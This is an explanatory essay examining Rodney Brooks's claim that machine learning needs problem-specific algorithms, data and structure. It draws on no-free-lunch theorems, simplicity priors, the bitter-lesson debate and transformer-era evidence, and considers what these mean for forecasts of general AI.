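# Does each learning problem need its own algorithm, data and structure? What the answer means for forecasts of general AI

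## What does it mean for a learning problem to need its own algorithm, data and structure?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a computer works out a rule from examples, or from trial and error, instead of following a rule that a programmer wrote. Spam filters, speech recognisers and chatbots all use it. Researchers disagree about how many purposes one such system can serve, and the answer affects when to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with something like the breadth of human ability. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory and a founder of the robot maker iRobot, argued in his September 2017 essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* that machine learning is brittle. He wrote that it takes a lot of preparation by researchers or engineers, special-purpose coding, special-purpose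 training data and "a custom learning structure for each new problem domain", and that people who forget this preparation expect general AI too soon.

This sentence differs between the essay's two versions. Brooks originally wrote of special-purpose coding "for processing input data". The shorter version, published in MIT Technology Review a month later, left out those four words, which turned a remark about getting data into the machine into one about programming in general.

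### Performance and competence

Brooks's sentence is part of an argument about how people judge ability. They judge it from small samples, which works when they are judging other people. A stranger in a foreign city who gives confident directions probably also knows how to pay for the bus. Someone who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also say what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far a person can throw one, and whether a three-month-old could join in. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce only the caption. They had no concept of a person, or of parks usually being outdoors. Brooks argues that people go wrong when they see a machine's performance (a correct caption) and credit it with the competence that a human captioner would have.

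Two years earlier, *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) discussed a different example, a program that correctly labelled an image as a baby with a stuffed toy. For each pixel, the program could give only a probability that it showed part of a baby. It might have mistaken a collage of baby parts for a baby, and it was useless to a robot that had to pick the baby up.

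The word "learning" makes the mistake easier to make. Brooks calls it a "suitcase word", the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's term for a word into which people pack many meanings. Learning to use chopsticks, for example, is a very different experience from learning a tune. When people hear that a machine has learned Go, they picture a person learning Go, who could cope with a small change in the rules. AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could not. More than 100 scientists supported the program, and part of the skill it showed was its engineers' skill in preparing it for one problem, which did not carry over when the problem changed.

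The warning about human judgement has held up better than the description of the machines. Chatbots that accept images now answer the Frisbee questions easily, so anyone who wants to defend Brooks today needs other examples. The robot and the baby would be more promising.

### The vocabulary

A telephone company wants to sort its customers' complaint letters by type. Its *learning problem* is to use examples to find a rule that also works on new cases, such as tomorrow's letters. The *training data* are the examples, say 20,000 old letters, each labelled by a clerk with its type. We can write them as pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where x is a letter and y its type. The learner returns a rule f, which is good if f(x) = y for most new letters. Getting the old letters right proves little, since the learner could have memorised them.

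A *learning algorithm* is the procedure that changes a model in response to data. The usual one is gradient descent, which measures the model's error and slightly adjusts each of the model's numbers, called weights, to reduce it. If the model files a billing complaint containing the word "refund" under "coverage", the next step strengthens the link between "refund" and the type "billing".

Many rules will fit the same 20,000 letters. *Inductive bias* is the set of assumptions that makes a learner prefer some of them over others. A model that only counts words assumes that word order does not matter, so it has to treat "I cancelled after you charged me" and "you charged me after I cancelled" as the same complaint, although only the second describes an obvious grievance. *Problem-specific structure* is whatever people build into the input processing, network design, reward or surrounding software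 for one problem. A hand-made list of the company's tariff names would count.

The remaining terms describe how developers make today's general models. *Pretraining* is the first, broad stage of training, on large amounts of general data. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next word across a great deal of public text. *Post-training* then trains the model for particular skills or behaviour. For example, training on thousands of instructions with good responses can teach a model to sort a letter when asked, where it might otherwise just continue the letter. In *reinforcement learning*, a model learns by trial and reward. For example, it writes many versions of a program, and a grader rewards the versions that pass the tests. *Transfer* is an improvement on one task caused by training on another, as when training on film reviews makes a model better at spotting angry customers.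 If the training makes the model worse at the other task, this is called *negative transfer*.

*In-context learning* means doing a new task from instructions or examples in the input, with no change to the weights. A model shown five sorted letters will sort the sixth. Whether this is learning is disputed. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* says that the model fetches a function it memorised during training and applies it. That would make "learning" a suitcase word here too. For the telephone company, the distinction doesn't matter as long as the model has memorised a suitable function.

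### Three things that "needs" can mean

Brooks wrote that machine learning "requires" all this preparation. "Requires" could express at least three claims, and different evidence counts against each.

The strongest version of the claim is that no machine could, even in principle, learn a new problem unless somebody had first built something for that problem. One system that mastered a problem nobody had prepared it for would refute this. Brooks does not hold this view. He says that general AI is of course possible in principle and that he would not have entered the field otherwise. His contrast between machine learning and the "sponge like" learning of humans also counts against it, because humans make rapid progress in a new domain without anyone rebuilding them for it.

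A more modest claim is that, with current methods, a system without problem-specific preparation does not perform well enough to be useful. This is the fairest reading of Brooks, since he speaks of "today's" machine learning, and on this reading his sentence could be true in 2017 and false in 2026. One counterexample would not be enough to refute it. The evidence against it would be a general system that reaches a usable standard on a wide range of new problems chosen by people who did not help build it. The system would also have to do this without a team quietly preparing it for each problem, which is the hardest condition to check.

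A weaker claim is that preparation merely gives the best result. A general system may do the job, but a specialised one does it better or with fewer resources. Refuting this requires a direct comparison on the same problems, with similar resources, in which the general system usually matches or beats the specialised one.

Each stronger claim implies the weaker ones, but not the reverse. If preparation is indispensable in principle, it is indispensable now, and if a system is useless without it now, then preparation improves the result. A specialised model that beats a general one by three percentage points therefore supports only the claim about best results. It gives little support to Brooks's conclusion about forecasts, since a general system that is adequate nearly everywhere could change a great deal even if specialised models beat it on every task.

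A problem can also need its own algorithm, data or structure without needing all three. It might need its own data but not its own algorithm, or the reverse, so "yes" or "no" to the whole of Brooks's sentence is rarely the right answer.

### The same problem in 2017 and in 2026

Suppose it is 2017 and the telephone company recognises eight types of complaint. It starts with the 20,000 letters its clerks have labelled. An engineer removes signatures and dates, chooses a vocabulary of 10,000 words and turns each letter into a list of word counts. She picks a simple model that gives each word a weight for each type, which makes 80,000 weights. The model adds up the weights of the words in a letter to get a score for each type, and picks the type with the highest score. She sets the weights by gradient descent and tests the model on 2,000 labelled letters that she kept out of training. When the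 company starts selling broadband and "installation" becomes a ninth type, the clerks label more letters and she trains the model again. The finished sorter can do only this job. It cannot summarise a letter, and it would be almost useless at a bank.

In 2026 an employee writes a page of instructions for a general model. The instructions define the eight types, explain how to handle a letter with two complaints, and include a handful of sorted letters. Adding a ninth type takes one more sentence. The same model will also draft the reply if asked. According to *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, pretrained models turned AI from an application into a general-purpose technology that people configure for specific uses.

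A good deal remains specific to the problem all the same.

| | Built in 2017 | Built in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | Standard procedure, with settings for this task | None; the weights stay as they are |
| Training data | About 20,000 labelled letters | None collected for the task; a handful of examples in the instructions |
| Structure | Text cleaning, word list, choice of model | The instructions; software that fetches letters and files the answers |
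| Meaning of the eight types | Implicit in the clerks' labels | Written out in words |
| Test data | 2,000 labelled letters | Perhaps a few hundred labelled letters |

Without the letters in the bottom row, which a person has sorted, nobody at the company knows whether the system works. The 2026 entry for training data also needs a qualification. The model did have relevant data, because the public text used in pretraining contains many complaints and angry reviews, but nobody had to collect it for this purpose. This makes complaint sorting an easy case for the general model. Public text contains far less relevant data for a factory that wants to use vibrations to predict when one kind of bearing will fail.

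Instructions can also take a lot of work to prepare. According to Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), Google claimed at its developer conference in May 2026 that a team of AI agents (models that carry out many steps using software tools) had built an entire operating system, reportedly from a single prompt. But a prompt can be one line or a specification of many pages, and engineers can put further preparation into the harness, the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and steps. The number of prompts is therefore a poor measure of how much work a problem still requires from the people who set it up, and the hours they spend would be a better one.

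### The ladder of generality

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe this kind of progress as a "ladder of generality". Each step up reduces the effort a new task takes. A programmer who writes sorting rules by hand is on a low rung, the engineer with her labelled letters is on a higher one, and the employee with a page of instructions is higher still. The ladder lets us ask how much preparation of its own a problem needs, which is easier to answer and more useful than asking whether it needs any.

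A little arithmetic brings out what is at stake. Let F be the shared cost of building a general system and c the extra cost of each new task. Then n tasks cost

F + n × c.

In 2017 F was small and c was large. If a complaint sorter cost $50,000 (an invented figure), a thousand such tools would cost $50 million, and each would need its own team. Climbing the ladder raises F and lowers c. At $500 a task, the same thousand would cost $500,000, on top of an F that an AI company has already paid. But c may not fall equally for all tasks, and the part that becomes cheap may not be the part that matters. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, stresses a big gap between models and products, and distinguishes inventing a method from building products with it and from the slower process of people adopting those products and adapting to them. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship,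 interprets the ladder itself as a picture of slow, messy, society-wide work that buying more chips can't speed up.

### Why a forecaster cares

If c stays high, capability spreads one problem at a time. Progress in sorting complaints is then weak evidence of progress in booking travel, and a forecaster should expect a long series of separate projects, starting with the valuable and easy ones. If c falls close to zero, many capabilities arrive together, and a single new model can change hundreds of kinds of work within months of its release.

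In the conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra trace much of their disagreement to this point. Narayanan says that systems can learn the awkward cases, so engineers will not always have to code them by hand. But systems can often learn them only by doing real tasks inside real organisations, which takes time however good the model is. Mistakes also do damage, and a shopping agent that buys the wrong thing does more than a research assistant that writes a poor report. Cotra asks what would happen if training on games, code and other simulated settings, where data are easy to get, carried over to the messy tasks. Narayanan agrees that significant generalisation of that sort would be "very much a point against the speed limit thesis".

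They agree on what to watch for, but observing it is harder. Cotra notes that a test of transfer has to use tasks unlike those in the training data, and outsiders do not know what the companies trained on. She worries that AI companies will reach a flexible, quick-learning system almost entirely through simulations and internal use, in which case the public would get little warning from the products it sees beforehand.

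## Is a learner that works on every problem possible?

If one learner could master every problem, nobody would have to prepare anything, and Brooks's sentence would be false. Such a learner is impossible if "every problem" means every conceivable way of matching answers to questions. The best-known proofs of this are the no-free-lunch theorems from the 1990s. They establish a much weaker claim than the one people often cite them for, that each problem needs its own tailored learner.

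### A proof in eight rows

Suppose three complaint letters, a, b and c, are each either about billing (1) or not (0). A learner sees the correct labels of a and b and has to predict the label of c. There are 2³ = 8 ways to label the three letters. If a and b are both 0, two labellings fit, 000 and 001, and the learner's prediction is right under one and wrong under the other. The same is true of the other three pairs of labels for a and b, so the learner is right under exactly four of the eight labellings, however it makes its prediction. A learner that expects c to resemble a and b does as well as one that expects the opposite, and neither does better than random guessing.

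Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the general result for supervised learning, which is learning from labelled examples. Let d be the training data, and let the error be the expected share of wrong answers on inputs that do not occur in d. If we average over all possible true rules with equal weight, any two learning algorithms A and B come out the same:

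E(error | d, A) = E(error | d, B).

For yes-or-no labels, both sides equal 1/2. Engineers often choose between algorithms by cross-validation, which means they hold back part of the data and keep the algorithm that does best on it. Under the theorem's assumptions, keeping the one that does worst works equally well. This result depends on scoring each answer as right or wrong. Wolpert noted that with squared error, some algorithms have an advantage from the start.

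In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready published a counterpart for search, in which an algorithm looks for the lowest value of some function, such as the cost of a delivery route, by trying one point after another. Averaged over all possible functions, all search algorithms that never try the same point twice perform equally well, by any measure of the values they find. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that a method that always heads downhill loses to one that heads uphill as often as it wins. This is because, as with the letters, the values already found carry no information about the rest when all functions count equally.

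### What the equal weighting assumes

We don't have to weight the eight labellings equally. Suppose letters that arrive together tend to be of one type, so that the constant labellings, 000 and 111, each have probability 1/4 and the other six each have probability 1/12.

| Labels of a and b | Labelling with c = 0 | Labelling with c = 1 | Chance that c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 000 (1/4) | 001 (1/12) | 3/4 |
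| 0, 1 | 010 (1/12) | 011 (1/12) | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 100 (1/12) | 101 (1/12) | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 110 (1/12) | 111 (1/4) | 1/4 |

After 0, 0, the chance that c is also 0 is 1/4 divided by (1/4 + 1/12), which is 3/4. When a and b differ, both learners can only guess. Overall, the learner that expects more of the same is now right two times in three, and its opposite one time in three. Only the assumption about letters has changed from before, not the learners.

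Equal weighting is a strange assumption. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, give the example of a sequence of a million 1s. Under equal weighting, the next symbol is still as likely to be 0 as 1. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg and the statistician Peter Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, agree with earlier critics that equal weighting amounts to assuming a universe in which nothing can be learned. We should expect all learners to tie in such a universe.

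Wolpert replies that he never advocated equal weighting and uses it as a tool for comparing algorithms. His more important result is a formula in which performance depends on how well an algorithm is "aligned" with the problems people actually give it. Thousands of person-years of research on the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities) have presumably produced algorithms aligned with the routes that interest researchers. The fact that the real world is not uniform is not enough to show which learner is better, because the contrarian learner would win if 001 and 110 had the extra weight instead. If we average equally over all possible weightings, the learners tie again.

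Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this last step repeats the disputed assumption one level up, and that Wolpert has to justify it. They seem right. A weaker statement still holds without any averaging. For every learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. Every such learner therefore has an inductive bias that prevents it from solving some learnable problems.

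They also point out that many standard algorithms take a *model* as well as data. A model is a family of candidate rules, such as "all straight lines". One algorithm might pick whichever member of the family makes the fewest errors on the training data, and this procedure stays the same whether the family consists of lines or of neural networks. The assumptions about the problem are in the model. This distinction is useful for assessing Brooks's claim. The theorems imply that a successful learner contains assumptions that suit its problems, but these assumptions need not be in the algorithm or differ from one problem to the next.

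### A preference for short programs

Simplicity is the usual candidate for an assumption that suits many problems, and two ideas from the 1960s define it precisely. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x in some fixed programming language. A million zeros have a low K, because a one-line loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a K of about a million bits, because no program does much better than listing them. Simple strings are rare, since at most a fraction 2^(1−k) of the strings of a given length have a program at least k bits shorter than the string itself. For k = 11, that is at most one string in 1,024. Weighting all strings equally therefore puts nearly all the weight on data without a pattern.

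In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned the preference for simplicity into a method of prediction. *Solomonoff induction* begins with every possible program and gives a program of L bits the weight 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. As data arrive, it discards the programs whose output contradicts them and averages the predictions of the rest by weight. If only a 10-bit program and a 15-bit program remain and they disagree about what comes next, the shorter one has 32 times the weight, so its prediction gets a probability of 32/33, or about 97%. If that prediction is wrong, the shorter program is discarded and the longer one determines the next prediction. The tilted table does something similar on a small scale, since "all the same" is a shorter description than "two 0s and then a 1".

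A single bias can serve many problems in this way because it gives complicated answers less starting weight instead of ruling them out. If some L-bit program generates the data and the predictor always chooses the answer with more weight behind it, we can limit how many mistakes it makes. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, because at least that much was behind the wrong answer. With a suitable encoding of programs, the total weight starts at no more than 1, so after m mistakes at most 2^(−m) is left. The true program is never wrong and keeps its weight of 2^(−L), so m cannot be larger than L. If a 1,000-bit program generates the data, the predictor therefore makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence runs, and it doesn't need to be told where the data come from.

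The method also covers the telephone company's problem. We write the letters and their types as one long sequence (letter, type, letter, type), end with a new letter, and ask what comes next. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, conclude that general learning is possible if the environment has some structure, and that nobody has to specify what that structure is. Wolpert objects that work of this kind assumes a particular weighting of problems, so it is unsurprising that some algorithms suit that weighting better than others. He is right, but the two positions are compatible, because the theorem rules out learning without assumptions and Solomonoff induction makes one very broad assumption.

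No computer can run Solomonoff induction, because some programs run forever without printing the next symbol, and no general procedure can distinguish them from programs that are merely slow. Rathmanner and Hutter say this is the major remaining issue, along with the difficulty of approximating the method in reasonably complex environments. Solomonoff induction therefore refutes in principle the idea that every problem must have its own bias, but it doesn't give engineers a program they can use.

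### Do real data and real networks prefer simplicity?

Goldblum and colleagues looked for the same preference in data and networks that people use in practice. They compressed a large set of Amazon reviews to 393.2 megabytes, including the decompression program. After random shuffling, the same data compressed to 836.7 megabytes, so much of the saving came from patterns in the original order. The gap was proportionally smaller for recorded speech, which compressed to 8.36 gigabytes in its original order and 9.69 gigabytes after shuffling.

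Their most striking experiment used convolutional networks, a design for photographs that has the importance of neighbouring pixels built into it. The researchers took tables about such things as airline delays and clicks on web pages, and turned each row into an image with one pixel for each feature. Neighbouring pixels now had no more to do with each other than neighbouring columns in a spreadsheet. A small nine-layer network nevertheless learned to predict the labels well. It also came with a mathematical guarantee. If a trained network compresses to K bits and had n training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

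true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

In an invented case with 20,000 examples, a network that compresses to 1,000 bits, and δ = 1%, the last term is about 0.13, so the network's error on new cases is at most 13 percentage points above its error in training. The guarantees for the real networks came close to the errors the researchers measured, even though the formula contains nothing about airlines or advertising. Simplicity alone thus accounted for most of the success. The experiment is evidence against the claim that a learner with the wrong structure is useless. But it did not compare the network with methods designed for tables, so it does not show whether a learner with the right structure would do better.

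Language models show this preference too. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, assigned exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that required longer formulas. (The sequence 0, 3, 8, 15, for example, comes from a short one, (2 + i) × i.) The researchers also had several sizes of the older GPT-2 each write 100,000 strings of 100 binary symbols. Random strings had an average complexity of 98.36. Untrained models with random weights averaged about 98.00, a tiny but statistically clear difference. The trained models averaged between 46.34 and 60.81, with the largest model lowest. On this measure, nearly all of the preference for simplicity came from training on text. A different test, on strings of ten symbols, found a much clearer preference in the untrained networks. Still, the longer strings suggest that a good part of a general model's useful bias comes from its data, and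 that its design supplies less of it than the paper's argument might lead us to expect.

Engineers have also often chosen a structure for each problem by hand, but Goldblum and colleagues argue that trial and error can do this job. They combined GoogLeNet, a small image network, with ViT, a large one, and added a penalty for relying on the large one. On CIFAR-10, a small collection of pictures, GoogLeNet alone scored 93.8% and ViT scored 72.0%. On ImageNet, a much bigger collection, GoogLeNet scored 69.8% and ViT scored 81.1%. The combination scored 93.9% on CIFAR-10 and 81.1% on ImageNet, as good as the better network each time. But on CIFAR-100, which has more categories than CIFAR-10, it scored 72.0%, about three points below GoogLeNet alone.

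The same reasoning extends to very large numbers of designs. Naming one model out of 100 million takes only 27 bits. Suppose an engineer tests all 100 million on 20,000 held-back examples and keeps the best. According to Goldblum and colleagues, there is a more than 99% probability that its error on new data will be within 3.4 percentage points of its test error. (Their formula actually gives 2.4.) They admit that trying every model would be impractical. The calculation also assumes that the engineer has 20,000 labelled examples from the problem itself. So it weakens the case for a hand-picked structure but doesn't reduce the need for data.

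### Failure without averaging

Some no-free-lunch results also hold without any weighting of problems. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, considers learners that watch an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predict each symbol before it appears. A learner succeeds if it is always right from some point on. Belot shows that every learner succeeds on only countably many sequences (we could number them first, second, third and so on) and fails on uncountably many. Once a learner has stopped making mistakes, its own predictions determine the rest of the sequence, so each finite opening has just one continuation on which the learner is right from then on. We can number all the finite openings, and therefore all the sequences on which the learner succeeds. The set of all endless sequences is too large to number, so uncountably many are left on which the learner fails.

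Allowing mistakes as long as their share shrinks towards zero hardly helps. The successes become uncountable too, but they still form what topologists call a meagre set, one that is negligibly small next to the failures. There is also no best learner. In some versions of the problem, a learner has what Belot calls an "evil twin", which succeeds only where the first one fails. We get one here by reversing all the learner's predictions. In other versions, for every learner there is another that succeeds in all the same cases and some more. Belot quotes the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who concluded decades before Wolpert's theorem that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine".

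These results still allow for a very general learner. Computer programs can generate only countably many sequences, so a learner could master all of them and still, by Belot's count, fail on almost every sequence. It would fail only on sequences that no program can produce, and it is hard to see why anyone would need to predict those.

Learners that can run on a computer are more limited, because for each of them there is a computable sequence on which it gets every prediction wrong. We can construct this sequence by running the learner and writing down the opposite of each prediction. But the sequence depends on the learner. Spammers can do something similar by testing their messages against a spam filter and rewording the ones it catches, whereas the vibrations of a factory bearing don't change in response to predictions.

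### Are people general learners?

Humans seem to show that general learning is possible, but some researchers deny that humans are general. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that evolution made us specialists in physical survival, and that we think we are general because we cannot see what we are missing. Chess feels harder to us than walking, but it proved much easier for computers. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, is good only by human standards, since writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult.

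Their second argument is that a system with finite energy that spreads it over infinitely many tasks has almost nothing left for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at those. They expect a system that specializes in folding proteins to do it better than any system that also has to fold laundry. They would therefore drop artificial general intelligence as a goal, aim for systems that quickly learn whichever tasks are useful, and judge those systems by how fast they learn. The AI researcher François Chollet holds a similar view. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, but he is willing to call humans general in a limited sense.

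LeCun had already argued about this publicly in December 2025, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. Universal intelligence would mean acting well in every computable environment. Hassabis calls the brain general in the sense that, like a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that humans have neither kind of intelligence. Even if the brain is roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, which they doubt, real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

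Both sides have a point, but neither standard is much use to a forecaster. With unlimited paper and several lifetimes, Carlsen could carry out a chess program's calculations by hand and play its moves, but nobody would say he had learned to play like the program. Hassabis's argument therefore relies too heavily on the condition "given enough time". On the other side, the set of functions that humans can handle is small only compared with the set of all possible functions, nearly all of which have no pattern. The human set includes medicine, plumbing and mathematics, which the paper lists as examples of what people can specialise in. If a machine could learn that set as efficiently as people do, its inability to learn other functions would hardly matter.

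The paper first uses the no-free-lunch theorem to object to definitions of AGI that cover everything computable. But the theorem weights all problems equally, and under that weighting a specialist and a generalist tie, so it gives no reason to prefer the specialist. One of the rejected definitions, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, gives simple environments more weight than complicated ones, so it falls outside the theorem's assumptions. The real obstacles to meeting that definition are that the ideal solution is uncomputable and that approximations take a lot of computation. The paper later cites the theorem for the claim that good performance requires assumptions about the target problems. That claim is right, and it is Wolpert's own point about alignment. But the theorem doesn't limit how many useful problems one set of assumptions can fit, and whether proteins and laundry have enough in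 common for one set to fit both is a question for experiments.

The argument from finite energy does not depend on the theorem. In the earlier formula, F + n × c, it counts only c, the effort each new task needs for itself, and ignores F, the shared effort. What a system learns about language, for instance, can be reused across a thousand tasks. Nobody is asking for a system that handles infinitely many tasks, either. The authors accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, and they warn about negative transfer when the tasks compete. Their main example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, which gained a lot from design choices made for a single problem. That is good evidence that such preparation gives the best result, but much weaker evidence that a system is useless without it.

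Goldfeder and colleagues also concede more to general methods than their title suggests. They expect that as computing power grows, people will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold, but they want to keep the focus on proteins. In terms of Brooks's sentence, the hand-made structure becomes less important, while the choice of what to train on stays specific to the problem.

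### Evidence from brains

Biology gives both sides some support. The psychologist C. R. Gallistel argues that animals have many specialised learning mechanisms, each suited to one kind of problem, much as they have separate organs for seeing and digesting. One of his examples is the desert ant, which wanders in search of food and then walks almost straight back to its nest. To do this, it must keep a running total of the distances and directions it has covered. A general rule that links events that tend to occur together would not compute that total.

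The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in 1978 that the whole cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, consists of variations on one basic circuit, and that each area's function depends mainly on its connections. Mriganka Sur's group at MIT redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the pathway that normally serves hearing. The auditory cortex then developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. Once grown, the ferrets treated a light that reached only this rewired pathway as something they saw. Their vision through it was less sharp than normal, and the cells were arranged less regularly, so the tissue was probably not entirely interchangeable.

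The ferret experiments show that one kind of tissue can learn two jobs, but the jobs are similar, since both involve finding patterns in signals from a sense organ. The experiments therefore give little evidence about whether cortex could do the ant's calculations. Nor is the ant much evidence about people, who learn calculus and chess although evolution cannot have prepared a mechanism for either. A fairly uniform cortex working alongside older, more specialised parts would fit all of these findings. Such a brain would depend heavily on preparation that evolution completed long before anyone played chess.

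## Has one algorithm replaced the many, and what is still built by hand?

AI research has moved some way towards Mountcastle's picture of the cortex, in which one basic circuit does many jobs. For decades, speech recognition, computer vision and machine translation were separate fields with their own methods. In the 1970s DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants used linguists' knowledge of words, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and the vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of hidden states that produce sounds with certain probabilities, and the statistical entries won. Vision researchers wrote programs that searched for edges and simple solids, and later used SIFT, a hand-designed method for describing distinctive points in a picture. Translation programs relied on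 grammar rules, and later on counts of which phrases matched in human-translated documents.

Neural networks trained by gradient descent took over all three fields during the 2010s. At first the networks still differed. Images went to convolutional networks, and speech and text mostly to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. The transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced for translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), removed much of that difference too. It cuts the input into pieces, represents each piece as a list of numbers, and repeatedly updates each piece with information from the others. To update piece i, it gives every piece j a weight

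w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d),

and then adds up the contributions v_j, each multiplied by its weight. The product q_i · k_j measures how relevant piece j is to piece i, and d is the length of the lists q and k. In the complaint "your engineer broke my router, and it was new", a trained model can give "router" a high weight when it updates "it". Nothing in the formula refers to words, so the pieces can also be patches of a photograph or slices of sound.

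### The bitter lesson and the better one

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued from this history that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective" (*The Bitter Lesson*, 2019). Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first, but progress stalls and a method that relies on search or learning eventually overtakes them. In 1997 a chess computer beat the world champion Garry Kasparov through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Search and learning also overtook hand-built knowledge in Go about 20 years later.

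Sutton's explanation is the falling price of computation. Computing power hardly changes during a typical research project, so adding human knowledge looks like the only way to improve. But if the price of computation halves every two years, the same budget buys 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much after 20 years, and methods that can use the extra computation do better. Sutton therefore wants researchers to build in only the methods for discovering structure, not what they have discovered themselves.

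Brooks (2019) replied six days later in *A Better Lesson*. He wrote that convolutional networks were a celebrated success of learning, but that people had designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. They also lacked some abilities of human vision. One network mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph sign, which no human would do, because people know that stop signs are red. Brooks argued that most learning problems still needed a person to design a specific network and training regime. He called it "sleight of hand" to move human work into network design and labelled data and then say that the machine had learned without people. He also objected to the cost, and predicted that each new learning problem would need new chips, because energy-saving hardware has to fit one network structure.

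Sutton and Brooks disagree less than their titles suggest. Sutton lists convolution among the few things that modern vision systems keep. His thesis is about the direction of change over decades, while Brooks adds up all the human ingenuity in a system at one moment. That total can stay large while the part specific to each problem shrinks. Brooks counts both F and c from the earlier formula, F + n × c, in his reply. That is fair if the question is what AI costs, but his 2017 sentence was about c. He was right that training the largest models would become too expensive for universities. His prediction about chips has been less accurate, because so many problems now use the transformer that the same chips work for all of them.

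### Frequency bands, convolution and tokens

Brooks returned to the argument in 2025, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, and extended it to speech and language. In end-to-end learning, one network learns the whole path from input to answer, but Brooks replies that engineers choose where that path starts and ends. He argues that speech recognition, image labelling and language models all succeeded because people had built "case specific pre-processing" for them, and he doubts that robots will learn dexterity while nobody has anything comparable for touch.

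His description of speech recognition is largely accurate. A microphone signal might arrive as 16,000 numbers a second. Software typically cuts it into frames of about 25 milliseconds, measures the energy in a set of frequency bands, and takes logarithms. Much of this comes from telephone engineers, who had worked out what a listener needs to understand a distant speaker. The practice continues in recent systems. *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (Kingsbury, Saon and colleagues, 2026) describes a recogniser that was the fastest on a public leaderboard on 4 September 2026. Its input is 80 frequency bands, measured 100 times a second, plus the rate at which each band is changing.

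But a speech recogniser can work without the frequency bands. Meta's wav2vec 2.0, from 2020, takes the raw waveform and learns its own first stage, though people chose that stage's structure, a stack of convolutions. Meta used a similar network in *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), a family of models that covers more than 1,600 languages. One of the models can transcribe an unfamiliar language from a few examples. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared Omnilingual ASR with 85 other systems. In English, its best version got 8.14% of words wrong, against 5.42% for the leader, and ranked 53rd. In five other European languages, its error rate averaged 4.39%, lower than the 4.81% for OpenAI's Whisper, which uses frequency bands.

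The low English rank may be due more to the number of languages than to raw audio. Srivastav and colleagues found that the English error rate of one NVIDIA recogniser rose from 6.05% to 6.32% when the company extended it from English to 25 languages. No comparison here changes only the input, so it is unclear how much frequency bands help, but a system can evidently be good enough to use without them.

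Built-in structure greatly reduces the number of weights needed to process images. A 224-by-224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so a layer that computed one output per pixel and connected every output to every pixel would need about 2.5 billion weights. A convolution slides a filter of, say, 3 by 3 pixels across the picture and uses the same nine weights everywhere, so a cat in the corner produces the same response as a cat in the middle. Brooks traces this design to the Japanese researcher Kunihiko Fukushima, who modelled it on cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys.

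Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google showed in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) that a network can recognize images well without the knowledge built into convolutional networks. Their vision transformer cuts a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and treats them like words in a sentence. When trained only on ImageNet, with about 1.3 million pictures, it did somewhat worse than convolutional networks of similar size. After pretraining on about 300 million pictures, it matched or beat the best of them and took less computation to train. The built-in knowledge helped when data was limited, but enough data made up for its absence.

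In 2024 Nguyen and colleagues went further and gave a transformer single pixels, without telling it which were neighbours. This also worked well, but the computation required limited it to small pictures. A 224-by-224 picture has 50,176 pixels, 256 times as many as its 196 patches. Attention compares every piece with every other, so using single pixels requires 256² = 65,536 times as many comparisons. Brooks had warned in 2019 that making a network learn what convolution provides would take many orders of magnitude more computation, which proved true for single pixels but not for patches.

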